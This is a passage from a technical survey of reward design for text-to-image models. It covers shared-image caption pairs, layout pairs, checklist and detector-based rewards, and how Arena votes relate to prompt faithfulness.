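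## Rewards redesigned to track composition

Researchers have redesigned rewards to address three possible reasons that rewards miss how words combine, so their results are also evidence about what causes the failure. If the cause is that this failure is seldom penalised in preference data, changing the data should help even if the model stays the same. If one score for a whole prompt is too coarse, splitting the prompt into questions should help. If VLMs misjudge where things are, a reward may need an object detector.

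### Adding pairs that share an image

Su and colleagues kept the model, the settings and the human choices fixed and added pairs consisting of one picture with a correct and an incorrect caption, so that looks couldn't decide the winner. They built 37,444 pairs from existing datasets, without new pictures or new labelling:

- CLEVR (8,750 pairs) has computer-drawn shapes, and the wrong caption swaps attributes between objects.
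- SpatialSense (9,712) and VSR (6,664) have photographs with statements about position, and the wrong caption reverses the relation.
- TallyQA (10,318) has photographs with things to count, and the wrong number is off by one.
- ColorSwap (2,000) has AI-generated images, with captions such as "a black mug with red liquid" and its reverse.

These made up 24% of the 157,209 training pairs. The rest were the human choices behind ImageReward.

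Three repairs that left the data alone had worked less well. Light fine-tuning barely preserved caption accuracy, and keeping the probability of "Yes" as the score preserved it at the expense of human choices. The third repair, merging, averages the trained weights with the original ones:

$$\phi_{\text{merged}}=(1-\lambda)\,\phi_{\text{base}}+\lambda\,\phi_{\text{trained}}.$$

No blend predicted human choices better than the fully trained model, and the blends' caption scores fell below a straight line between the scores of the two models being blended. All the blends used the trained model's scoring layer, which had adapted to the trained network, so a mismatch between that layer and the blended networks may be part of the reason.

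The table shows what the added pairs did for Qwen3-2B, in percent.

| Test | Before preference training | Human choices only | With shared-image pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winoground | 75.9 | 66.8 | 71.6 |
| SugarCrepe, swaps | 93.4 | 84.4 | 91.9 |
| WhatsUp | 91.2 | 73.2 | 92.2 |
| Position, CV-Bench | 87.3 | 78.9 | 74.5 |
| Counting, CV-Bench | 60.4 | 59.0 | 71.7 |
| Counting, CountBench | 82.8 | 82.9 | 90.2 |
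| Human choices predicted | 55.3 | 66.3 | 66.3 |

The average over all eight caption tests returned to 85.3%, almost exactly where it was before preference training. This slightly overstates the recovery, because the counting pairs raised the model's counting scores well above their starting point. On the six tests without counting, the average fell from 90.0% to 80.9% with human choices alone and rose to 86.8% with the added pairs, recovering about two thirds of the loss. With SmolVLM2, the added pairs recovered a little under two thirds of the loss on all eight tests.

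The position score on CV-Bench fell, even though over 16,000 of the added pairs were about position. Su and colleagues don't explain the drop. The same score rose with SmolVLM2, from 55.5% to 62.9%, so the drop may be specific to one model or one run.

To test how much of the benefit comes from the pairing itself, Su and colleagues trained the VLM on the same sources formatted as ordinary questions and answers, while its scoring layer learned from the human choices. The eight-test average reached 82.2%, achieving over half of the improvement seen with pairs. Practice at counting and locating things evidently helps in either format, but the pairs help more, especially on WhatsUp (92.2% with pairs, 80.8% without).

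MJ-Bench's pairs of generated pictures are a better check than these caption tests, which have the same form as the added pairs. Agreement with the human labels rose from 62.4% to 68.0% overall, and from 67.1% to 75.0% on spatial relations. It also rose by 7 points on actions, which none of the altered captions targeted.

Su and colleagues used their reward to select the best of 50 pictures for each GenEval prompt. The selected pictures scored 64.5% with the generator SD-Turbo and 78.1% with FLUX.1-schnell. The paper reports an average gain of 4.0%, which is about the mean lead over seven other rewards. The lead over the second-best reward was 2.1 points on SD-Turbo (HPSv3) and 2.4 on FLUX.1-schnell (CLIP). CLIP came second despite being at chance on position, so this can't be a very sensitive test of composition. The version trained without the added pairs was only slightly worse at selection,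 and not consistently.

In reinforcement learning, the added pairs made a much larger difference. Both versions of the reward were used to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on prompts from Pick-a-Pic's users, not from GenEval. With the reward trained only on human choices, the GenEval score fell from about 46% at step 10 to about 39% at step 50. With the full reward, it rose to 61.5%. Unlike selection, training repeatedly updates the generator towards what the reward favours, so the harm from a modest bias can accumulate.

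The average advantage over other rewards in training was 5.5%. But the 61.5% isn't impressive in itself. These runs switched off guidance, and guidance alone raised the untrained generator to 63% in the *DiffusionNFT* table.

None of the alterations adds or removes a negation. Relations with no clear opposite, such as "leaning against", got no wrong captions. The gain on actions suggests that some of what the reward learns carries over to cases it wasn't trained on, but Su and colleagues didn't test negation.

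### Looks still matter after the image is fixed

Khan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Latent Reward Alignment for Text-to-Image Flow Matching Models*, trained a reward only on shared-image examples, without human choices between pictures. They generated pictures with GPT-Image-1.5 and discarded 25% to 30% of them by hand for wrong content, artefacts or an unwanted style. They paired each of the 5,007 training pictures with its correct prompt and four to seven altered ones.

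The target score depended on how much of the prompt was wrong. For a picture of a pink cat and yellow scissors in a forest, the correct prompt had a target of 1, a prompt with one wrong colour had 0.75, and a prompt with both colours wrong had 0.5. When Khan and colleagues used plain right-or-wrong labels instead, the reward still usually ranked the correct prompt first, but it correctly ordered only 74% of prompt pairs with different targets, compared with 99% for graded targets. This matters in group-relative training because often no picture in the group is fully right, so the reward has to score a picture with one mistake higher than a picture with two.

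Like the reward in *DRM*, this reward adapts the generator's own network and can score unfinished pictures. Khan and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval's prompts and tested it on two other benchmarks. In the "fast" runs, they left out guidance and the KL penalty.

| Trained on | GenEval 2 | T2I-CompBench++ | HPSv3 on GenEval 2 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward | 18.1 | 52.4 | 6.66 |
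| GenEval's rules | 23.4 | 59.4 | 7.13 |
| GenEval's rules, fast | 22.7 | 58.6 | 4.45 |
| GenEval's rules and an aesthetic score, fast | 12.5 | 55.2 | 6.89 |
| Shared-image reward, fast | 21.4 | 59.4 | 8.07 |

The shared-image reward did about as well as GenEval's rules on composition, and its pictures scored higher on HPSv3. The higher HPSv3 scores need explaining, because no picture was labeled as better than another in the training examples.

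Khan and colleagues tested this by scoring 200 pictures from each of three sources, all rated fully correct by a VLM judge. The reward averaged 0.97 for pictures from GPT-Image-1.5 and 0.82 for those from untrained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The score therefore still depends on how a picture looks, even though the training data did not directly teach this. That data paired correct prompts only with polished pictures, so an unfamiliar look may simply lower the reward model's confidence in a match.

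The difference of 0.15 is more than half of what the reward should deduct for one wrong colour. Some of that difference may reflect real errors, because VLM judges pass some wrong pictures and the untrained generator makes more of those than GPT-Image-1.5 does.

### Pairs that differ in layout

Tang and colleagues instead kept the prompt fixed and varied the picture. They built 80,000 training pairs the same way as their 365 test pairs. For each pair, they used one generator (Qwen-Image, HunyuanImage-2.1 or Seedream 4.0) to make one picture from the original prompt and another from a version of the prompt with altered spatial relations. The picture from the original prompt counted as the winner.

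Tang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on these pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss to make a reward called SpatialScore. It picked the right picture in 95.8% of the test pairs. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 60.2% when it compared the two pictures directly, and HPSv3, a preference reward that also has 7 billion parameters, scored 65.2%. Ordinary preference training evidently fails to teach position because of its data, since a model of the same size learns it from pairs in which position decides the winner. They say that SpatialScore surpasses leading commercial models, but its lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro is two or three pairs.

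Part of the 95.8% may come from uneven checking. The winning picture had to match its prompt, while the losing one only needed a different layout and did not have to match its own altered prompt. Winners may therefore be tidier on average, and the test pairs have the same bias.

After reinforcement learning with SpatialScore, FLUX.1-dev improved on every spatial measure that Tang and colleagues tried. The table gives its accuracy on long prompts, where training on GenEval's rules had done much harm. GPT-4o judged the results in the first three rows, and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged those in the last two.

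| Long prompts | Untrained | GenEval's rules | SpatialScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIIF-Bench, basic relations | 0.758 | 0.577 | 0.845 |
| TIIF-Bench, attributes and relations | 0.677 | 0.510 | 0.715 |
| TIIF-Bench, relations and reasoning | 0.645 | 0.482 | 0.675 |
| UniGenBench++, 2D layout | 0.819 | 0.445 | 0.891 |
| UniGenBench++, 3D layout | 0.742 | 0.405 | 0.801 |

Qwen-Image, a stronger generator, also improved on all five, by 0.014 to 0.064. These judges come from different companies than the reward's VLM, so they are less likely to share its blind spots. However, Tang and colleagues didn't have people rate the results.

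The improvement carried over less well to GenEval's short prompts. The position score rose from 0.19 to 0.37, which is still low for a generator trained specifically on position. Many of GenEval's prompts describe odd combinations, while the training prompts describe ordinary kitchens and market stalls. The counting score rose by the same amount, from 0.70 to 0.88, although the altered prompts changed only relations. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from the generator getting better at drawing everything the prompt mentions.

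### A checklist for each prompt

A reward trained on either kind of pair learns to detect only the mistakes that someone thought to include in the data. A checklist can cover anything in the prompt that a language model can turn into questions.

Ban and colleagues have Gemini 3 Pro write yes-or-no questions for each prompt and link them by dependency, as DSG does. The judge's answers then turn into scores as follows:

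$$y_q=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if any question that } q \text{ depends on has failed},\\ 1 & \text{if the judge answers "yes"},\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}\qquad s=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{q}y_q.$$

For the cube prompt, the questions could be the ones below. One picture has a red cube but no spheres, and the other has both objects with their colours swapped.

| Question | Depends on | No spheres | Colours swapped |
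|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Is there a cube? | – | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Are there spheres? | – | 0 | 1 |
| 3. Is the cube red? | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4. Are the spheres blue? | 2 | 0, not asked | 0 |
| 5. Are there exactly two spheres? | 2 | 0, not asked | 1 |
| 6. Is the cube to the left of the spheres? | 1, 2 | 0, not asked | 1 |
| 7. Is the picture free of cones? | – | 1 | 1 |
| Score | | 0.43 | 0.71 |

The dependency rule penalises a missing object heavily, since a picture without the spheres fails four of the seven questions. The picture with swapped colours scores 0.71 with or without the rule. The checklist's sensitivity to composition comes from its separate questions. Once every picture in a training group contains the cube and the spheres, questions 1 and 2 add the same amount to every score. That amount cancels when training subtracts the group's average, so only the remaining conditions can make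 one picture score higher than another.

Question 7 is a weak point because only "yes" earns credit, so a requirement that there be no cones has to become a question containing the negation. Every judge that Elfatairy and colleagues tested handled negated questions worse. If the question writer asked "is there a cone?" instead, the generator would be rewarded for drawing one. Ban and colleagues' published instructions to the question writer don't mention exclusions.

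Other errors can arise when the language model splits the prompt. Ban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write a second set of questions for 310 long prompts and used both sets to score pictures from eleven generators. The two sets ranked the generators' average scores in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.99. But for the eleven pictures made from a single prompt, the correlation between the two sets of scores averaged only 0.67. Training compares pictures made from the same prompt, so the lower correlation is the relevant one. It means the choice of question writer noticeably affects which pictures the reward favours.

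### Errors in the judge's answers

Ban and colleagues compared the judges' answers with those of one person, who answered 1,810 such questions about 100 pictures. Gemini 3 Flash matched the person's answers 93.0% of the time, and Qwen3.5-27B, the judge used in training, matched them 91.9% of the time. A judge that always answered "yes" would have matched 70% of the time. When the person answered "no", Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5-27B agreed 81% to 85% of the time, while the older Qwen3-VL-32B agreed only 49% of the time.

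A prompt in the training set has 18.5 questions on average, so an accuracy of 91.9% means about one and a half wrong answers per picture. Under the dependency rule, one wrong answer can make other questions fail automatically. One test prompt describes the god Vishnu with eight arms and specifies what each hand holds. When Gemini 3 Flash was asked one question at a time, it answered no to whether the figure had exactly eight arms but yes to whether it had four on each side. When it answered all the questions at once, it also answered no to both questions about four arms on a side, so all eight questions about the hands failed automatically.

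Normalisation can amplify a rare error. If all 24 pictures in a group are right and the judge wrongly fails one of them on one question, that picture gets an advantage of $-\sqrt{23}$, or about −4.8. Random errors of this kind should average out over many groups, but consistent ones will not. The judge's accuracy was measured on pictures from an untrained generator, and its accuracy on pictures from a generator trained for a thousand steps to increase the judge's scores is unknown.

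### Combining the checklist with PickScore

The checklist doesn't measure looks, so Ban and colleagues paired it with PickScore. To keep the reward with the larger spread from dominating, they used GDPO (group reward-decoupled normalisation), a method that other researchers had developed, which normalises each reward $r_k$ separately before adding:

$$A_k(x_i)=\frac{r_k(x_i)-\mu_k}{\sigma_k},\qquad A(x_i)=\sum_k w_k\,A_k(x_i).$$

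After 1,250 steps on FLUX.1-dev, faithfulness rose by 10.5% and PickScore by 3.5%. Training on the checklist alone raised faithfulness by 6.8% but lowered PickScore by 2.5%. Faithfulness means the checklist score on new prompts, so the evaluation closely resembles the reward. On DPG-Bench, using other researchers' questions and Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the score rose from 0.902 to 0.935.

A direct comparison on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium doesn't support crediting the separate normalisation. Gemini 3 Flash chose the run with separate normalisation over the one with a plain sum in 51.3% of comparisons on 1,000 prompts, which could be chance. On faithfulness, the plain sum won by 57.2% to 42.8%. The faithfulness figures are rough because Ban and colleagues extracted the verdicts from the judge's written reasoning with keyword rules, which left 30% to 40% of them unclassified.

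They also removed parts of the reward one at a time. The table shows how often the full method beat each variant.

| Variant | Overall | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| No dependency rule | 54.2% | 52.5% |
| The same 15 general questions for every prompt | 53.4% | 62.1% |
| Questions about looks in place of PickScore | 51.7% | 39.7% |

Ban and colleagues stress the dependency rule because removing it lowered overall performance the most. But writing questions for the particular prompt mattered much more for faithfulness. The general questions include "Is the spatial arrangement consistent with the prompt?", which leaves the judge to work out all the relations itself. The last row suggests that PickScore reduces faithfulness somewhat, the reverse of what happened on FLUX.1-dev. Each variant was trained only once, so neither result is secure.

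The human study is the best evidence that the combination improved the pictures. In 1,899 votes on pairs of pictures, people preferred the Stable Diffusion version trained on PickScore and the checklist 64.1% of the time, though some of its competitors were weak, such as the version trained on ImageReward. It won 55.9% of 760 votes against the untrained generator and 56.2% of 274 votes against the version trained on PickScore alone, with uncertainties of about 3.5 and 6 percentage points. People gave a single preference for each pair, so the votes don't show how much of this modest advantage came from faithfulness.

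### Detectors with a reasoning step

A checklist reward relies on a VLM to judge whether the cube is to the left. *SpatialReward* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses detectors to locate the objects first. A fine-tuned VLM splits the prompt into what the picture must contain and what it must not. Detectors that accept any object name, including "cube" and "cone", then draw boxes around the objects they find. Other models estimate depth and the direction an object faces, or read text in the picture, and CLIP identifies the colour of each cut-out object.

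Several of these checks give partial credit. With $\hat N$ objects found and $N^{*}$ requested, the count reward is

$$R_{\text{count}}=e^{-|\hat N-N^{*}|},$$

so three spheres instead of two earn 0.37, and four earn 0.14. Qwen2.5-VL then receives the requested relation, the boxes and the scores from these checks, reasons through them step by step and gives a score. The total is

$$R=\sum_{c\,\in\,\text{required}}R^{+}(c)\;-\sum_{c\,\in\,\text{excluded}}R^{-}(c).$$

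The subtraction lets the reward account for "no cone" without a negated question. But the detectors' outputs affect the total only through the VLM's score, so the VLM can still override or misinterpret them. It can also rely on an incorrect bounding box, a risk when one object partly hides another.

Zhou and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with several rewards on the same prompts about spatial relations. Their own benchmark, SpatRelBench, adds depth, the direction objects face and the placement of written text.

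| Trained on | GenEval | Position | Attribute binding | Counting | SpatRelBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| PickScore | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.24 |
| ImageReward | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| UnifiedReward | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| SpatialReward | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.42 |

The rise in GenEval's position score from 0.28 to 0.98 is huge, but GenEval grades images with a detector and a CLIP colour classifier, much as the reward does. SpatRelBench also uses specialised models of these kinds. The same generator's scores barely changed on two benchmarks with other evaluators, rising from 83.96 to 84.08 on DPG-Bench and from 0.45 to 0.46 on WISE. FLUX.1-dev's DPG-Bench score collapsed after training on GenEval's rules but held steady after training with SpatialReward, so a reward that uses detectors needn't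 ruin a generator's handling of long prompts.

Some of the numbers are hard to reconcile with other work. ImageReward judges layout no better than chance, yet training on it raised the position score from 0.28 to 0.70. Drawing the two objects clearly apart would raise the score, but it shouldn't raise it that much if the reward doesn't distinguish left from right. Zhou and colleagues report a GenEval position score of 0.67 for untrained FLUX.1-dev, while Tang and colleagues report 0.19. The two groups must have run the test differently, so comparisons within each paper are more reliable than comparisons between them.

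Removing parts of the reward gave the clearest evidence of what each part does. Without the detectors, the trained generator's GenEval score dropped from 95.2% to 70.3%, close to the untrained 67%. Without the reasoning step, GenEval was still 94.2%, but SpatRelBench fell from 37.1% to 27.9%. The main comparison gives the full method 0.42 on SpatRelBench, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Reasoning apparently adds little for "left of" and more for relations that can't be determined from bounding boxes alone, such as "on" rather than "above". Removing the penalty for excluded content lowered GenEval to 90.5% and SpatRelBench to 25.9%, but neither score measures how well the reward handles prompts with exclusions such as "no cone".

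People labelled 500 pictures made by GPT-4o as spatially right or wrong. SpatialReward's scores had a rank correlation of 0.63 with their labels, compared with 0.51 for UnifiedReward and 0.48 for ImageReward. That is a real improvement, but SpatialReward still disagrees with the labels in many cases, which a generator could exploit. Zhou and colleagues don't report human labels for pictures from the generators they trained.

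## What users ask for and what they vote for

Researchers or language models wrote most of the prompts in the tests above. Ban and colleagues took theirs from Arena, a public website where people type a prompt, compare the results from two unnamed generators and vote for the picture they prefer. Those prompts show what people want from an image generator.

### A typical prompt

The training sample has about 10,000 English prompts from January to March 2026. The median prompt produced 17 checklist questions. The median length was 393 characters, or about 65 words, and the longest prompt had over 17,000 characters.

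On average, 6.9 of a prompt's 18.5 questions could be answered on their own, such as "Is there a robot?" The other 63% depended on the answer to another question because they asked, for example, about an object's colour or pose, or how two objects relate. A reward that checked only for the named objects would therefore cover little more than a third of a typical request.

Prompt length also varies with the user. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) expect novices to write briefly and professionals to give detailed specifications, so *Qwen-Image-Bench* splits its 1,000 test prompts evenly between short and long ones.

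For Arena-T2I Hard, Ban and colleagues picked 310 Arena prompts that were especially long and demanding, with a median of 31 requirements. In one, the user asked for a portrait of a young woman with two pupils in each eye, a tattoo with specified text on her right collarbone, and a silver cross in her left ear. That prompt produced 74 questions, and the best system failed about 17 of them.

### The leaderboard

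Arena turns votes into a score, where a 400-point lead means winning ten votes for each one lost. The table compares these scores with the share of requirements each system met, as judged by Gemini 3 Flash. DPG-Bench is the older set of long prompts.

| System | Arena-T2I Hard | DPG-Bench | Arena score | Arena rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image (Nano Banana Pro) | 85.5% | 97.0% | 1244 | 3 |
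| Grok Imagine | 84.9% | 96.5% | 1170 | 8 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 79.6% | 97.0% | 1242 | 4 |
| Recraft V4 | 78.7% | 95.6% | 1109 | 29 |
| Wan 2.6 | 76.8% | 95.4% | 1132 | 21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (Nano Banana) | 76.8% | 95.4% | 1152 | 14 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 72.2% | 95.9% | 1115 | 27 |
| Imagen 4 Ultra | 68.0% | 96.1% | 1148 | 17 |
| Imagen 4 | 65.9% | 94.7% | 1130 | 22 |
| HunyuanImage 3.0 | 60.9% | 94.7% | 1151 | 15 |
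| Ideogram 3 | 52.3% | 89.4% | 1049 | 42 |

Recraft V4 ranks fourth of the 11 models in faithfulness and HunyuanImage 3.0 ranks tenth, but HunyuanImage ranks higher in votes, at 15th to Recraft's 29th. Their Arena scores imply that HunyuanImage would win about 56% of votes between the two.

Ban and colleagues conclude that public rank is a weak proxy for faithfulness. That is fair for Recraft and HunyuanImage but a little strong for the whole table. Across all 11 systems, the rank correlation between votes and faithfulness is 0.64, though with so few systems the true value could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9. Without Recraft and HunyuanImage, the correlation is 0.87. The three systems with the highest Arena scores are also the three most faithful.

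The two measures also use different prompts, since the votes cover everything people type on Arena and the faithfulness scores cover only the hardest requests. On DPG-Bench, ten of the 11 systems score between 94.7% and 97.0%. If ordinary Arena prompts are about as easy as DPG-Bench's, the best and worst of those ten would differ by less than half a requirement, on average, on a prompt with 17. Even users who put exactness first would then often vote based on looks.

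The 85.5% depends on who writes the questions. With GPT-5.4's longer question lists, every system scored 5 to 9 points lower, and Grok Imagine tied with Gemini 3 Pro Image.

### Newer systems

GPT-Image-2, which is not in that table, led Arena by over 240 points in April 2026, according to *A New Top Banana* (2026). A model with a lead that large wins about 80% of votes against the runner-up. GPT-Image-2 also tops Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, another ranking based on blind votes.

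The same system ranked first of 18 on *Qwen-Image-Bench*, scoring 65.2 on English prompts. The benchmark's judge is a VLM trained on ratings from 80 professional annotators from art academies. The leader is therefore the same by professional standards and by popular vote, but the benchmark score combines alignment to the prompt with looks, realism and creativity.

*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) measures exactness separately from looks, which GPT-4.1 rated. Its 801 prompts have requirements that a program can check, such as 23 dice that add up to 131. The strict score is the share of prompts for which a picture meets every such requirement.

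| System | Looks, out of 10 | Strict score | With partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, drawing with code | 4.61 | 40.5 | 56.1 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 5.08 | 23.9 | 40.0 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 4.62 | 15.1 | 28.4 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 5.51 | 14.9 | 29.6 |
| Nano Banana | 2.99 | 5.5 | 15.3 |

These scores correlate strongly with votes on three public arenas, which counts against the idea that voters ignore exactness. Nano Banana Pro is an exception, since it has the best score of any image generator but ranks only in the middle by votes. The choice of prompts may explain part of that. Hu and colleagues kept prompts on which five systems did badly, and GPT-Image-2 was one of those systems but Nano Banana Pro was not. GPT-Image-2's strict score of 10.2 is therefore probably too low relative to the others.

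A correlation across systems also can't show why people vote as they do. A company with more computing power and better data may produce a generator that follows prompts more exactly and makes more attractive pictures, and users could then choose it for its looks. Votes within one category are a bit more informative. According to Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena*, MAI-Image-2.6 gained 91 points over its predecessor in text rendering, where mistakes are easy to spot, but it also improved in every other measured category.

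### Two readings of a vote

When a user votes for a picture that misses part of the prompt, they may have overlooked the mistake, which makes the vote a poor measure of what they asked for. If they noticed the mistake and still preferred the picture, a preference reward should follow the vote, and a checklist should not overrule it.

Votes alone can't show whether users missed a mistake or noticed it but didn't care much. Suppose two pictures are equally attractive, but one misses a requirement. If a quarter of users notice and 90% of them choose the faithful picture, while those who don't notice choose at random, the faithful picture gets 60% of the votes. It would also get 60% if everyone noticed but few people cared much. Pointing out the mistake before the vote would distinguish the two cases, because the share would rise to 90% in the first and stay at 60% in the second.

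Arena could ask the same voter which picture matches the prompt and which one they would keep. It could also look at what people do next, since a user who retypes the prompt with more emphasis on a missing detail evidently wanted it. Having people vote between drawings GPT-6 Astra makes with code and GPT-Image-2.5's pictures would test how much exactness they will give up for a better-looking image.

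Both readings are plausible. Few people are likely to check 17 requirements before voting. But Arena users vote on their own prompts and know which details they care about, whereas a checklist counts the shoes as much as the face. A language model may even have written some of the longest prompts, including details the user never chose.

In one of Ban and colleagues' comparisons, Gemini 3 Flash judged a generator trained on a simpler list of questions more faithful than their main version 54.8% of the time, yet preferred the main version overall. That fits the second reading, but it shows how one model weighs faithfulness against looks, not how users do.

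The second reading also assumes that a generator trained on a reward fitted to votes will make the same trade-off as the voters. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* provides a good test, because its preference reward was learned from about 5 million Arena votes. Training on that reward alone made the generator FLUX.2-dev steadily less faithful to prompts, while its images looked as good as before or better. Even when the best checkpoint was compared with the original model, Gemini 3.5 Flash picked the checkpoint only 50.7% of the time, and GPT-5.4 only 41.7%.

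Those judges are VLMs, but Ban and colleagues' human voters also seemed to like Stable Diffusion less after it was trained on HPSv3. This is probably because the votes used to train the reward compare pictures from ordinary generators, most of which include nearly everything in the prompt. Training on the reward then leads to pictures with more omissions than those voters usually saw, which the reward has little basis for scoring. So even if users knowingly give up some exactness for looks, training on a preference reward alone can reduce exactness more than they would accept.

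### Wishes that the prompt leaves out

A literal checklist has the opposite problem. When the same study trained FLUX.2-dev on a checklist alone, Gemini 3.5 Flash picked the trained model's pictures over the untrained model's only 36.6% of the time. The trained model's pictures lost detail, and some lost the scenery or style specified in the prompt.

Combining the checklist with a preference reward worked better but encouraged the generator to add unrequested objects. One prompt was for children's toys that appear only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. The trained generator also put a solid wooden horse on the table. That picture would earn a reward on a question such as "is there a toy horse?", although the user didn't want a solid toy.

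Penalising whatever the prompt didn't request would be the wrong fix for many prompts. Someone who asks for a country road in an Impressionist style will probably be happy with flowers beside it, but someone who asks for a "top down pixel trader space ship with no background" will not. The researchers had a language model classify 10,000 training prompts by how much freedom each one leaves. It labelled 31% strict, 44% neutral and 24% open, with "cat in red moccasins" as an example of an open prompt. They applied the penalty only to the strict prompts.

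The table gives the share of comparisons that each trained version won against untrained FLUX.2-dev. The researchers ran each recipe twice, once with the reward from Arena votes and once with PickScore. Each figure is uncertain by about 2.5 points.

| Rewards | Arena reward, Gemini judge | PickScore, Gemini judge | Arena reward, GPT judge | PickScore, GPT judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7% | 46.1% | 41.7% | 51.7% |
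| Preference and checklist | 58.9% | 57.7% | 55.7% | 53.7% |
| The same, with the penalty on every prompt | 60.5% | 52.0% | 55.6% | 49.9% |
| The same, with the penalty on strict prompts only | 64.2% | 58.1% | 56.2% | 61.1% |

With PickScore, penalising additions on every prompt was worse than not penalising them. Restricting the penalty to strict prompts helped in all four columns, though by less than a point in one. On 791 prompts from *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, the version with no penalty won 55.6%, the version with a penalty on every prompt won 49.9%, and the restricted version won 56.3%, so the restriction mainly avoided the harm done by penalising every prompt. The researchers trained each version only once and reported its best checkpoint, so the exact sizes of the gains are uncertain.

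The labels are also guesses about what users wanted. Two of the researchers labelled 400 prompts as strict or not, and their labels matched the language model's 89.5% of the time. The model's labels missed 22 of the 122 prompts that the researchers considered strict. The researchers, too, worked from the text without asking the users. The training set also excluded very short prompts, which probably leave out the most about what users wanted.

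The researchers then examined 205 failures of the best version from this stage and found two recurring faults. The first was garbled or unrequested text. In one picture, meaningless strings of letters cover a napkin, although the prompt didn't ask for any writing. A user who doesn't mention text almost certainly doesn't want gibberish, but a checklist drawn from the prompt wouldn't normally include a question about it.

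The second fault was a drift towards photographic realism. A prompt asking for the storybook style of the illustrator Elsa Beskow produced something close to a photograph. The prompt specified the style, so a checklist could include a question about it. But one question out of 17 is only 6% of the checklist score, and a preference for realistic pictures can easily outweigh that.

To deal with both faults, the researchers had a VLM look for them during training and cancel the preference reward of any picture that had one. If $z$ is a picture's normalised preference reward and $v$ is 1 when the VLM finds a fault and 0 otherwise, training uses

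$$\bar z = z - v\,\max(z,0).$$

A faulty picture with a reward of 1.5 gets 0 instead, while one with a reward of −0.5 keeps it. Pictures without faults earn no bonus. When the researchers did reward pictures for being free of faults, the win rate with the Arena reward was 52.6%, compared with 63.5% when they cancelled positive rewards for faulty pictures. The checks for faults didn't raise the overall win rate, which was 64.2% without them. But the versions with and without the checks tended to fail on different prompts, and averaging their weights raised the win rate to 66.0%.

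In live voting, this averaged version of FLUX.2-dev scored 1202 on Arena, 69 points above the untrained generator, so it would win about 60% of votes between the two. A second generator, Ideogram 4, gained about 20 points from the stage without fault checks, just outside the uncertainty. These votes show that users liked the combined recipe, but not which part they liked, because no version trained on preferences alone went to a live vote.

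Some unstated requirements follow from the prompt. If a fist squeezes a ripe tomato tightly, juice should burst out, even if the user doesn't mention it. *Easier Painting Than Thinking* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) tested 38 generators on both stated elements and implied ones like the juice. Nano Banana Pro, the best system, scored 89.7 on stated elements and 82.7 on implied ones. Qwen-Image-2512, an open model, scored 83.7 and 51.7.

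When a language model rewrote the prompts to spell out what they implied, the original Qwen-Image's score on implied elements rose from 49.3 to 72.7. Much of its difficulty was evidently in working out what the picture should contain. Drawing it was sometimes a problem too, as when a rewritten prompt explicitly asked for a car with square wheels and the wheels still came out round.

A checklist can cover the tomato juice if its writer thinks of it, and the questions in this benchmark do cover such implied details. However, language models wrote the prompts and gave their implied elements definite answers. When a prompt asks for a cat in red moccasins, there is no right answer for what should surround the cat, and a vote may be the better guide there.

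### Control through wording

A prompt gives users control over a picture only if changing the words changes the picture as they intended. Let $c_1$ be "red cube, blue sphere", $c_2$ the prompt with the colours swapped, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ the pictures that match them. The effect of the swap on the odds between the pictures is

$$K(p)=\frac{p(x_1\mid c_1)\,/\,p(x_2\mid c_1)}{p(x_1\mid c_2)\,/\,p(x_2\mid c_2)}.$$

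Idealised training with a KL penalty multiplies the odds of $x_1$ against $x_2$ by $e^{(r(x_1,c)-r(x_2,c))/\beta}$. If the reward gives each picture the same score under both prompts, this factor is the same in the numerator and denominator of $K$ and cancels. So $K(p^{*})=K(p_{\text{ref}})$, and training on such a reward gives users no more control over which object is red, however long it runs.

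Users can even lose control in practice. Suppose the original generator draws the matching picture 60% of the time for either prompt, and the reward is enough higher for $x_1$, because of its looks, to multiply its odds by six. A user who types $c_1$ now gets $x_1$ 90% of the time. A user who types $c_2$ gets $x_1$ 80% of the time and the picture they asked for only 20%. $K$ hasn't changed, but swapping the words now changes the chance of $x_1$ by 10 points instead of 20.

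This argument covers only what reward training adds. Generators first learn from captioned images, and the best already bind colours to objects reliably in simple prompts. Real training also departs from the ideal because it changes weights that all prompts share. A reward for complete, coherent pictures may therefore improve counting too, as may have happened in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

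Users can also try again and pick the picture they want. If a generator met each of 17 requirements 95% of the time, independently, 42% of its pictures would meet them all, and a user would need two or three attempts on average. With 31 requirements at 85.5% each, fewer than 1% of pictures would meet them all, and a user would need about 130 attempts on average. Real failures aren't independent, so the true number of attempts may be much lower, but trying again works better for short requests than for long ones.

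Rewriting the prompt can help more. A user whose generator ignores "not red" can ask for a white cup instead. On *GenOlympiad*, having the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the prompts raised GPT-Image-2.5's strict score from 14.9 to 33.0. Most of the gain came from prompts where the rewriter could work out the answer in advance. On prompts that require a calculation, such as the one with the dice, the score rose from 6.5 to 55.8. On spatial and 3D prompts it fell from 18.4 to 12.5, probably because clearer wording doesn't help if the generator can't turn it into the right layout.
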